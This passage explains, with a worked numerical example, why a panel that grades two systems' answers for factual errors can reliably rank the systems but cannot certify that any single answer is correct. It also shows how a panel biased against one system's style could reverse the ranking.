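- The share of split verdicts, and how often unanimous verdicts were wrong.

### A panel that can rank systems but not certify answers

Suppose a panel checks 1,000 answers from each of two systems for factual errors. It fails 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. System A gets 10% of its answers wrong and system B gets 20%.

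| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers that the panel fails | 70 | 140 |
| Right answers that the panel fails | 90 | 80 |
| All answers that the panel fails | 160 | 220 |
| Wrong answers among those it passes | 30 of 840 (3.6%) | 60 of 780 (7.7%) |

The panel fails 16% of system A's answers and 22% of system B's. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points, so there is little doubt that the panel ranks A first. Across both systems, the kappa between the panel's verdicts and the correct labels is 0.54.

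The same verdicts don't reliably show whether any one answer is right. More than half of the answers from A that the panel fails are right, and 3.6% of those it passes are wrong. A company that can tolerate errors in only 1% of its published answers couldn't rely on a pass from this panel, no matter how many answers it had used to compare the systems.

Even the ranking depends on the panel making errors at the same rates for both systems. If the judges were biased against A's style and rejected 18% of its right answers instead of 10%, they would reject about 23% of all A's answers and rank B first. Checking more answers with the same panel would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. To detect the problem, people would have to label answers from each system and compare the panel's error rates. With 100 right answers from each, the margin of error on the 8-point difference in false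 rejections would be about ±10 points, so the check could easily miss the problem. With 300 from each, the margin would be about ±5.5 points.
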